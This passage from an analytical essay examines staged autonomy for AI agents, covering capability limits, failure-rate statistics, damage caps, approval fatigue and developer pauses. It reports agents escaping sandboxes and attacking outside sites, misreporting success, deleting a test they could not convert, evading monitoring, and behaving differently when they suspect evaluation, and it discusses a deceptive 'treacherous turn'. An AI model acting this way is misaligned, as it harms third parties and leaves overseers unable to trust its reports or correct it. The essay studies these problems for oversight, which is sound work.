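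OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were still in research tests, supposedly the most confined stage. OpenAI had closely monitored the model its staff were using and withdrawn it, but had let its research tests continue after two warnings.

### Who may use the model

Developers can also widen the group of users in steps. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has similar programmes for approved users, called Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, according to 日本時事新聞.

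This kind of staging is attractive because approved users get the full ability. In principle, it comes close to fully separating capability from the risk of deliberate misuse, provided the developer picks the right users and nobody steals their accounts.

The benefit doesn't last, however. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so a restricted release gives defenders roughly that long before anyone can download a comparable model. They may not be able to use that time well, since recorded fixes have lagged far behind the flaws Project Glasswing has found.

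Vetting users also does nothing to stop an agent from misbehaving when its user means well. In all the 2026 break-ins, the people running the models were professional testers whom any vetting programme would have approved.

### How capable a model may be built

A developer may need to stage a model's development as well as its release if the model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

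In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. This applies staged autonomy to capability, since each larger run depends on evidence from a smaller one.

A company may fall behind its rivals if it alone grants autonomy in stages. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). At each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. The limits would move as confidence in safety improved and people's own abilities grew, according to *OpenAI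 proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

The suggested yardstick came from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gave probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to the token that actually came next, then

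$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The average $L$ is called the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7, and models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

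Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to become more aware of tests. His essay proposes that companies stop at a first limit until they reach some concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be or exactly what would count as passing it.

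Perplexity is useful because a developer can measure it before the model has done any work as an agent. It might also serve as a warning of a general jump in ability, whereas a test of dangerous skills covers only the dangers that somebody thought of.

Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same text, and the sum in the formula is 900 for both. If one splits the text into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,300, its loss is 0.69, and it appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

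Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with two objections that are harder to address. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable even if the companies count tokens in the same way. Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, a difference that a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed.

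Kaplan fears that such a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The Hugging Face case gives his fear some support, since OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Pachocki did propose using perplexity alongside other measurements. Judging by Kaplan's figures, the limit would probably have to rely heavily on those other measurements, and nobody has yet agreed on what they are.

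The proposal also depends on companies reporting honestly on themselves. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator with its own secret text could measure every company's model on the same material, which would answer his first objection but not his second.

### Should the last stage ever come?

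All these schemes leave open how far the stages should go. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that developers should never build fully autonomous agents. They reason that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, because an agent's mistakes can then spread further before anyone can correct them. They illustrate the value of human checks with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing the report with other warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues accept that partially autonomous agents can be worth having, as long as people keep meaningful control.

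Part of the disagreement is about how to define levels of autonomy. "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" ranks agents by how much the model's output controls the program around it, with agents that write and run new code at the top. Nearly every coding agent now does that. Stripe's agents do it on disposable machines with no access to real customers, and people review the code before it is deployed. Feng and colleagues instead rank agents by how involved the user is, so writing and running code wouldn't be enough to put an agent at level 5, their highest level.

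Feng and colleagues partly agree about the danger. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions. The first is work so complicated that human intervention would make the result worse, though somebody would have to show that it does. The second is work in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. This exception depends on the sandbox being secure, as OpenAI's agents demonstrated.

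Other designs never grant full autonomy. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of autonomy for medical systems. A system first flags problems, then drafts recommendations that people review, and finally acts directly in a few clearly defined situations. People continue to supervise the system even at the third level, however well it has performed.

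Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest where a mistake is permanent and a person has time to catch it, as with deleting live payment records. It is much weaker for rerunning tests on made-up payments, where an approver would only add delay. It is hardest to apply when a fault starts charging customers twice at three in the morning, because waiting for an engineer also does harm. In that case, the company could let the agent pause new charges by itself but require a person to approve the repair.

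## What does a good record at one stage show about the next?

A company that gives its agent more freedom after a few good months is assuming that the agent rarely fails and that this will still be true when it can do more. Testing the first assumption is a statistical problem, and it takes far more tasks without a failure than most people would guess. The second assumption is harder to test, because a record from one stage can't include situations that arise only at the next.

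### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the payment company's agent has finished $n$ tasks without a failure. If each task fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the luckier the company must have been. The usual method is to find the value of $p$ at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

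The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the resulting 95% upper bound on the failure rate, $3/n$, the rule of three. The last column of the table uses the 400 refunds a week from the earlier example.

| Clean tasks | Failure rate still possible | Failures in a million tasks at that rate | Time needed at 400 refunds a week |
|---|---|---|---|
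| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17 months |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 144 years |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1,440 years |

An agent with 1,000 clean tasks may well fail much less often than the bound of 3 times in 1,000, but we can't tell from the record alone. If one of those tasks had gone wrong, the bound would rise only to about 4.7 in 1,000.

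All this assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang 2026), the research group Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. At a rate of 2%, the chance of 1,000 clean tasks in a row is about one in 600 million. A company with such a record may have a much better agent, but it should also check whether it has been relying on the agent's own reports.

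Careful searches miss failures too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company relied on an agent for the scan that missed the January break-in because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose its incidents quickly.

Staged autonomy makes the problem worse because the company checks less of the agent's work as it comes to trust the agent, so it is slower to collect evidence that the trust is deserved. While staff approve every refund, 1,000 refunds give 1,000 checked results. Once they check only one in 20, 1,000 refunds give 50 checked results, and the bound is 3 in 50, or 6%.

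### Long jobs and shared mistakes

A low failure rate per step can still produce a high failure rate per job. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes 20 of them without a mistake only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$).

The same arithmetic applies to rare, harmful mistakes. If the 1,000 clean tasks were short repairs of ten tool calls each, the company has seen 10,000 clean calls, so up to 3 calls in 10,000 could still go wrong. An overnight job might take 500 calls. The chance of at least one bad call is then as high as

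$$1 - 0.9997^{500} \approx 14\%$$

So a record that limits failures to 0.3% of short repairs would allow them in one overnight job out of seven.

Alenezi considers the independent case optimistic, because errors are often correlated and one can lead to another. That is right if the 95% comes from testing single steps, since a mistake at step 3 may spoil steps 4 to 20. But if 5% of all steps fail and the failures are concentrated in a few jobs, more than 36% of jobs will finish without a mistake. This concentration also produces long stretches without failures, which make an agent look safer than it is.

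Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together. Suppose a larger company's agents all run the same model and make 1,000 refunds a day. If each refund has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the company sees about one bad refund a day. Suppose instead that refunds go wrong only on the one day in 1,000 when a bank sends its data in an unusual format and every copy misreads it the same way. The average is the same, but the company gets 1,000 bad refunds in one day.

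After 500 days, the company with independent errors would have seen around 500 errors. The company with shared errors has a 61% chance of having seen none. If it saw none, it could use its half a million clean refunds to calculate an upper bound of 6 errors in a million, when the true rate is more than 150 times higher. That calculation wrongly treats the refunds as independent, when only the days are. Applying the rule of three to 500 clean days gives an upper bound of one disaster on 0.6% of days, or about two a year.

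*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) reports a small-scale example of this at a Vietnamese bank. An agent in shadow mode was checking new customers against the UN sanctions list. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Every copy of the agent would have made the same mistake on those names, and no number of tests on customers without accents in their names would have revealed it.

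### Why the next stage is different

Giving an agent more access puts it in situations that it has never faced. Say the coding agent moves from the test database to the live one, and one task in 100 now involves something new, such as a customer disputing a charge while the agent is changing it. For the other 99, the old bound of 0.3% still holds. For the new one, the record gives no bound at all. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as

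$$0.99 \times 0.3\% + 0.01 \times 100\% \approx 1.3\%$$

A million more clean tasks on the test database wouldn't bring this below 1%. That is a worst case, and an agent that is careful with made-up customers will probably take most of the same care with real ones. But that expectation rests on a view about how the model generalises, and the number of clean tasks is no evidence for that view.

Deliberate testing fills only part of the gap. Luong Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and checked them against 125 real regulatory requirements. Their method, which works from a structured description of an industry's rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for the common method of inventing typical users. Even the better method left about half of the known rules untested, and a new stage also brings problems that no rule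 covers.

The agent itself may change as well. Alenezi points out that the company supplying the model can update it at any time, so an agent never reaches a final state that somebody could test once and trust. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues have unusually good data from OpenAI's own chatbots on how much behaviour changes between versions. They tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

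The same data show that the old record has some predictive value. The assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was hard to beat, and the researchers' much more elaborate method predicted better in only 11 of the 20 categories. An update seems to leave many behaviors mostly unchanged and alter others noticeably. It can also add new ones, as when GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search.

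Luong Tuan and Sanyal tie each certificate to one version of an agent. That is sound, but it makes long records almost impossible. The 30,000 clean refunds in the table take 17 months to collect, and few companies will keep the same model for that long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), by contrast, cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones, though it lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

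### Behaving well only when watched

The agent considered so far has been careless at worst, but in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a deceptive one that would defeat staging altogether. An AI with bad goals that understood its position would see that people give more freedom to systems that behave well. It would therefore behave well while it was weak and confined, and stop once it had enough power that nobody could correct it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. He argued that friendly and unfriendly systems both have reason to behave well in a sandbox, so people can't use good behaviour there to tell them apart.

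We can make this precise with Bayes' rule. Suppose the payment company initially sees a 90% chance that its agent is sound, a 9% chance that it is careless and fails once in 100 tasks, and a 1% chance that it is pretending. The agent then completes 1,000 tasks without a failure.

| Theory | Chance beforehand | Chance of 1,000 clean tasks | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | About 100% | 98.9% |
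| Careless | 9% | 0.004% | Less than 0.001% |
| Pretending | 1% | About 100% | 1.1% |

The clean record makes it very unlikely that the agent is careless. The chance that it is pretending rises slightly, because a pretending agent was just as likely to produce that record as a sound one. That chance would still be 1.1% after another million clean tasks.

The 1% is invented, and much of the argument depends on it. Nobody has found a deployed model carrying out a long plan of this kind, and the agents in the 2026 incidents were not subtle about what they were doing. The treacherous turn also requires a model to have stable goals that extend beyond its current job, which today's agents may not have. But a milder version of the problem arises if a model simply behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. That can happen without any plan, and researchers can measure it.

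### What evaluation awareness implies

In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The model was in an evaluation, so it was right to wonder. The figure doesn't show that it was hiding anything, or that it would have acted differently if it had not wondered. What it does is widen the range of conclusions that fit a good result. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and let $f_{\text{test}}$ and $f_{\text{real}}$ be its failure rates when it does and doesn't. The tester observes only the mixture:

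$$f_{\text{observed}} = a\,f_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,f_{\text{real}}$$

When a model suspects a test in 96% of runs ($a = 0.96$), an observed failure rate of 1% could mean that it fails 1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. It could also mean that the model never fails when it suspects a test and fails 25% of the time when it doesn't, since 0.04 × 25% = 1%. If the model had suspected a test in only half the runs, the same observed rate would mean a failure rate of at most 2% in the other half.

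If a model suspects it is being tested, its good results become weaker evidence. An attack on somebody during such a test still counts against it, as Järviniemi and colleagues concluded from AISI's July replay. Bengio and colleagues add that a model which recognises tests might also hide its abilities, and so appear to fall below a limit on dangerous capabilities.

It is less clear whether models actually behave differently when they think they are being tested, and the evidence is mixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a similar result. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden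 shortcut in 34% of runs of one tempting task, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong.

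These findings may be more consistent than they first appear. The line in the Fable experiment described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which nearly reveals the objective. A model that thinks a test is about honesty may behave more honestly, and one that thinks it is about finishing difficult tasks may bypass a restriction that it would respect in real work. If so, how often a model suspects a test matters less than what it thinks the tester wants to see.

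Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test cannot correct for this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor.

### When a damage cap makes a weak record enough

The most robust reply to all these problems is to make sure that being wrong is affordable. If a bad task can cost at most $B$, and letting the agent act alone saves $V$ per task, then the company comes out ahead whenever the failure rate is below $V/B$. After $n$ clean tasks the rate is probably below $3/n$, so the record is long enough when

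$$n \ge \frac{3B}{V}$$

For refunds, $V$ might be two minutes of a clerk's time, worth 50p. For repairs to the live database, it might be £200 worth of an engineer's time.

| Job | Most one failure can cost | Saved per task | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds of up to £50 | £50 | £0.50 | 300 |
| Live repairs, no usable backup | £1,000,000 | £200 | 15,000 |
| Live repairs, losses limited by frequent backups | £10,000 | £200 | 150 |

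At 100 repairs a month, 15,000 clean repairs would take more than 12 years and 150 would take six weeks. The backups cut both the possible loss and the required record to a hundredth. A company that wants to give its agent more autonomy will nearly always find it quicker to lower the possible loss $B$ than to wait for $n$ clean repairs.

A limit on each task isn't enough when copies of the agent fail together. If all 400 refunds in a week went wrong at £50 each, they would cost £20,000, so the company also needs a limit on the total. The refunds average £30 each, or about £1,700 a day, so a rule in the payment system that stops the agent at £2,500 a day would rarely block normal refunds. If staff check a few refunds every morning, a day when every refund goes wrong costs £2,500 before somebody notices.

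If the company can afford to lose £2,500, it hardly needs to rely on the agent's record. The daily limit works the same way whether the agent is careless, has been tricked by a customer, shares a mistake with all its copies or has been faking good behaviour for a year. No other reply covers that last case as well.

A daily cap has gaps, though. An agent that made only a few bad refunds a day could get past the morning check for a long time, and those losses add up. The cap also can't limit the harm from a stolen customer list, because one leak is permanent. And the agent must not be able to change the cap, so the cap still depends on how strong the sandbox is. If the agent can break into the system that enforces the cap, $B$ is whatever that system was protecting.

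### Replaying real cases

A company can learn about a new model by giving it old tasks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how this works for chatbots. OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write another, and counts how often the result is bad. After release, it does the same count on real traffic to check how accurate the forecast was.

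Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a bad behaviour changed substantially, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the calculator trick. Williams and colleagues predicted it would appear 1.7 times per 100,000 messages, but it appeared 35.2 times, mainly because the replay didn't imitate the real tools well enough.

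Replays also partly solve the awareness problem, because a model that can't tell a replay from real use can't behave well only in the replay. When asked whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly identified nearly all of the traditional tests.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents' tools change things, so a new model could delete a real database table during the test. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool results. With these resources, it imitated the tools well enough that a judge did little better than chance at telling imitated sessions from real ones.

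This is the natural way for the payment company to handle a model update. It could replay last year's 20,800 refunds overnight and, if none failed, put the failure rate below about 1 in 7,000. It couldn't show that the rate was much lower than that, because it would have no more past refunds to replay. OpenAI has far more data, but says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A million replays would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million cases.

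The larger gap is that past sessions only cover what an agent was allowed to do at earlier stages. If an agent has never had access to the live database, none of its past sessions involve using it, so replaying them tests a new model only on the old tasks. OpenAI gives a similar warning about new tools, which lead people to use a model in ways that don't appear in old conversations.

### Smaller steps and a look inside

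Operators can at least grant new access in smaller steps. The coding agent might first read the live database, then change the records of a few invented customers in it, then change the records of 1% of real customers. Each step exposes the agent to fewer unfamiliar situations than granting all the access at once would, and any failure affects fewer people.

Splitting the move into small steps takes time. With ten steps and 1,000 clean repairs required at each, the company would need more than eight years at 100 repairs a month. With the backups in place, it would need only 150 repairs at each step, and all ten steps would take 15 months. Small steps are practical mainly when a damage cap has already made short records acceptable. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's scheme requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy. They present this as a design choice, but $3B/V$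 gives a reason for it, since $B$ usually grows as the agent gets more freedom.

Some access, such as a password to a database, can't be granted in small steps. Small steps would also catch an agent that was faking good behavior only if it was impatient, because a patient one would wait until it had enough access to make misbehaving worthwhile.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models will probably be better at concealing their awareness of tests, which is a reason to examine what a model computes as well as what it does. Anthropic already did some of this in its audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far any awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. The judge connected awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But that choice could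 have been to take more care or less. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

A good internal test could lower the chance that an agent is pretending, which 1,000 clean tasks can't do. Suppose a test flagged 80% of pretending models and 10% of sound ones. If the payment company's agent passed, the chance that it was pretending would fall from 1.1% to about 0.25%. But nobody can measure the true detection rate, because that would take a supply of models known to be pretending. Researchers can train some models to pretend, but those might be easier to catch than one that learned to pretend by itself.

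## Do users and companies keep the limits in place?

The £2,500 daily cap on refunds protects the payment company only until someone raises it. After a few good months, somebody will point out that the cap blocked real refunds on the busiest day of the year and suggest a higher one. The engineer who approves the coding agent's commands will probably start approving them faster. Both changes can happen without the agent escaping any restrictions, so limits that pass every test can still weaken in ordinary use.

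### Approving without reading

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing one, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. It also found that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with users paying less attention to each request the more they saw.

The 93% approval rate could come from careful or careless review. Suppose the coding agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 930 are fine, 60 are pointless and 10 are harmful. An engineer who reads them all and refuses the pointless and harmful ones approves 93%. An engineer who refuses 70 at random also approves 93% but stops, on average, fewer than one harmful request. To tell them apart, we would need to know which requests they refused.

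Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the agent is going off course. This may catch problems that step-by-step approval misses, such as a series of commands that look harmless individually but together cause harm. But users interrupt the agent only after it has started, which is fine for a bad file edit that an engineer can undo and much worse for the deletion of live payment records. Anthropic also expects users to find it harder to notice when an agent is going off course as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

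Some approvals come too late to help. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings and ran commands in them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer. Approvals can also become outdated, because a tool on someone else's server can change after the user approves it. The approval may then cover something the user has never seen.

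### When a boundary can replace supervision

Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so an engineer who used to see 100 a day would now see 16 and could spend six times as long on each without spending more time overall. The remaining requests also deserve more attention, because they tend to be for something the sandbox forbids.

Auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user, reduces the work further. According to Anthropic, it catches about 83% of overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user wanted) and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 10 of 10,000 commands were overeager, auto mode would stop about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless commands. The engineer who refuses 7% of commands at random would, on average, stop fewer than one overeager command and block about 700 harmless ones. An attentive engineer might beat auto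 mode, but few people will read 10,000 commands attentively. The 83% figure is for overeager actions, so it may not hold for attackers who keep adjusting their attempts.

Anthropic says a tight boundary lets users relax their supervision, so it offers a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. The arithmetic supports this if the boundary holds. Suppose the coding agent attempts something harmful in 1% of tasks and could do £10,000 of damage each time. Without a boundary, the expected damage would be up to £100 per task.

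| | Share of bad actions missed | Most one can cost | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, wide access | 17% | £10,000 | £17 |
| No review, tight sandbox | 100% | £1,000 | £10 |
| Auto mode, tight sandbox | 17% | £1,000 | £1.70 |

The company can turn off the review and still be safer than it was before adding the sandbox, because the sandbox cuts the damage tenfold and the review cuts it only sixfold. Whether it should do so depends on the review's drawbacks. Having a person approve the work takes time on every task, and that person may not be reading what they approve. Auto mode uses some computing time and wrongly blocks a few commands, so the company has much less reason to turn it off.

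### How access grows

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access had since become routine and had made the company's developers more productive. Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, and agents had begun to do work that once needed a person or a whole team, so restricting their access meant giving up more useful work.

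Both are sensible reasons to grant access, but neither makes a failure less damaging. The second would increase access even if agents weren't getting safer.

A small model shows why a sensible company might respond to a safer agent by accepting more harm. Suppose wider access makes the coding agent more useful, but each extra bit of access adds less than the one before. If the blast radius is $B$ pounds, say that a repair is worth $2\sqrt{B}$ pounds to the company. With probability $p$ the repair goes wrong and costs the full $B$. The company chooses the $B$ that leaves it with the most:

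$$\max_B \left(2\sqrt{B} - pB\right) \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{B}} = p \;\Rightarrow\; B = \frac{1}{p^2}$$

Expected harm per repair is then $pB = 1/p$, which rises as the failure rate falls. The table shows the effect of a better model that halves the failure rate.

| | Old model | Better model, same access | Better model, access chosen again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
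| Blast radius | £10,000 | £10,000 | £40,000 |
| Value of a repair | £200 | £200 | £400 |
| Expected harm | £100 | £50 | £200 |
| Net benefit | £100 | £150 | £200 |

The company's choice is reasonable, since its net benefit is highest in the last column. But the expected harm has doubled, even though the agent fails half as often.

The result depends on how useful further access is. If the value of a repair rose with the logarithm of $B$, the company would double the agent's access and the expected harm would stay the same. If the agent already had everything it could use, the company would have no reason to grant more, and the expected harm would fall to £50. An agent that reruns tests on made-up payments probably has all the access it can use, while one that could take over more of the night shift with each new permission does not.

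Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to mandatory car safety features by driving less carefully. Later studies have often found a smaller effect than he did, so we shouldn't assume that agents' owners will cancel out every safety gain by taking more risks. Anthropic's description of its own access is suggestive, but it is one company's account and doesn't measure the total risk.

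The model also assumes that the company pays for all the damage, but some can fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. If the payment company bore only half the cost of each failure, it would treat failures as half as expensive as they are. With the old model's 1% failure rate, it would choose a blast radius of £40,000. Each repair would then be worth £400 and do £400 of expected harm, half of it to other people. The company would gain £200 per repair on average, but the company and those other people together would gain nothing.

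Letting access expire is one way to slow the growth. For each session, Claude Cowork gets a credential with reduced permissions that can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. The payment company could grant access to the live database for one repair at a time. Somebody would then have to approve each renewal, though after a few months people could start approving renewals without reading them, as they do other requests.

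### What OpenAI's limits cost it

Companies that develop models are also tempted to loosen their limits. OpenAI kept some of its limits in 2026 even though this significantly disrupted its research. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one.

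In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety. Its framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the "Critical" threshold. After the two weeks, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

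OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high. If the monitored work uses 40 of a cluster's 100 processors, monitoring it takes 8 more, or about 7% of the enlarged cluster. Even if OpenAI monitored everything the cluster did, monitoring would use 20 of 120 processors, or a sixth. The compute needed also varies a lot between jobs, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

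Under OpenAI's rule for this monitoring, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. This should resist approval fatigue better than permission requests, which a tired engineer can dismiss by clicking "yes". However, false alarms can interrupt useful research if staff can't explain them in time.

The rule may not have worked as intended on 20 September. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the agent that had contacted an outside chatbot, which was far too long if the alert was top-priority.

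OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had assumed in its safety case that the agent couldn't reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would wait to resume until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. The suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), though OpenAI announced the wider pause only on 25 September. When training resumed, frontier models no longer had any internet access. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as other problems emerge, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

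Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. This is an unusually direct example of a developer giving up a useful ability, at least temporarily, because of the behaviour that came with it.

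These decisions are good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a real loss to keep a limit, but weaker evidence that it will keep doing so, because the pauses were short and OpenAI decided when they started and ended. Companies can also weaken written commitments. Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

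According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had already disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations during its tests. Those tests ran without the usual safeguards, so the break-ins don't refute the claim, but they make it harder to accept on Anthropic's word.

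### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer that doesn't trust a model with the public could keep it for its own staff. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies were debating this in November. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and as difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

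The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of the staff at two large companies. Still, their account fits what OpenAI has published about its own models' escapes.

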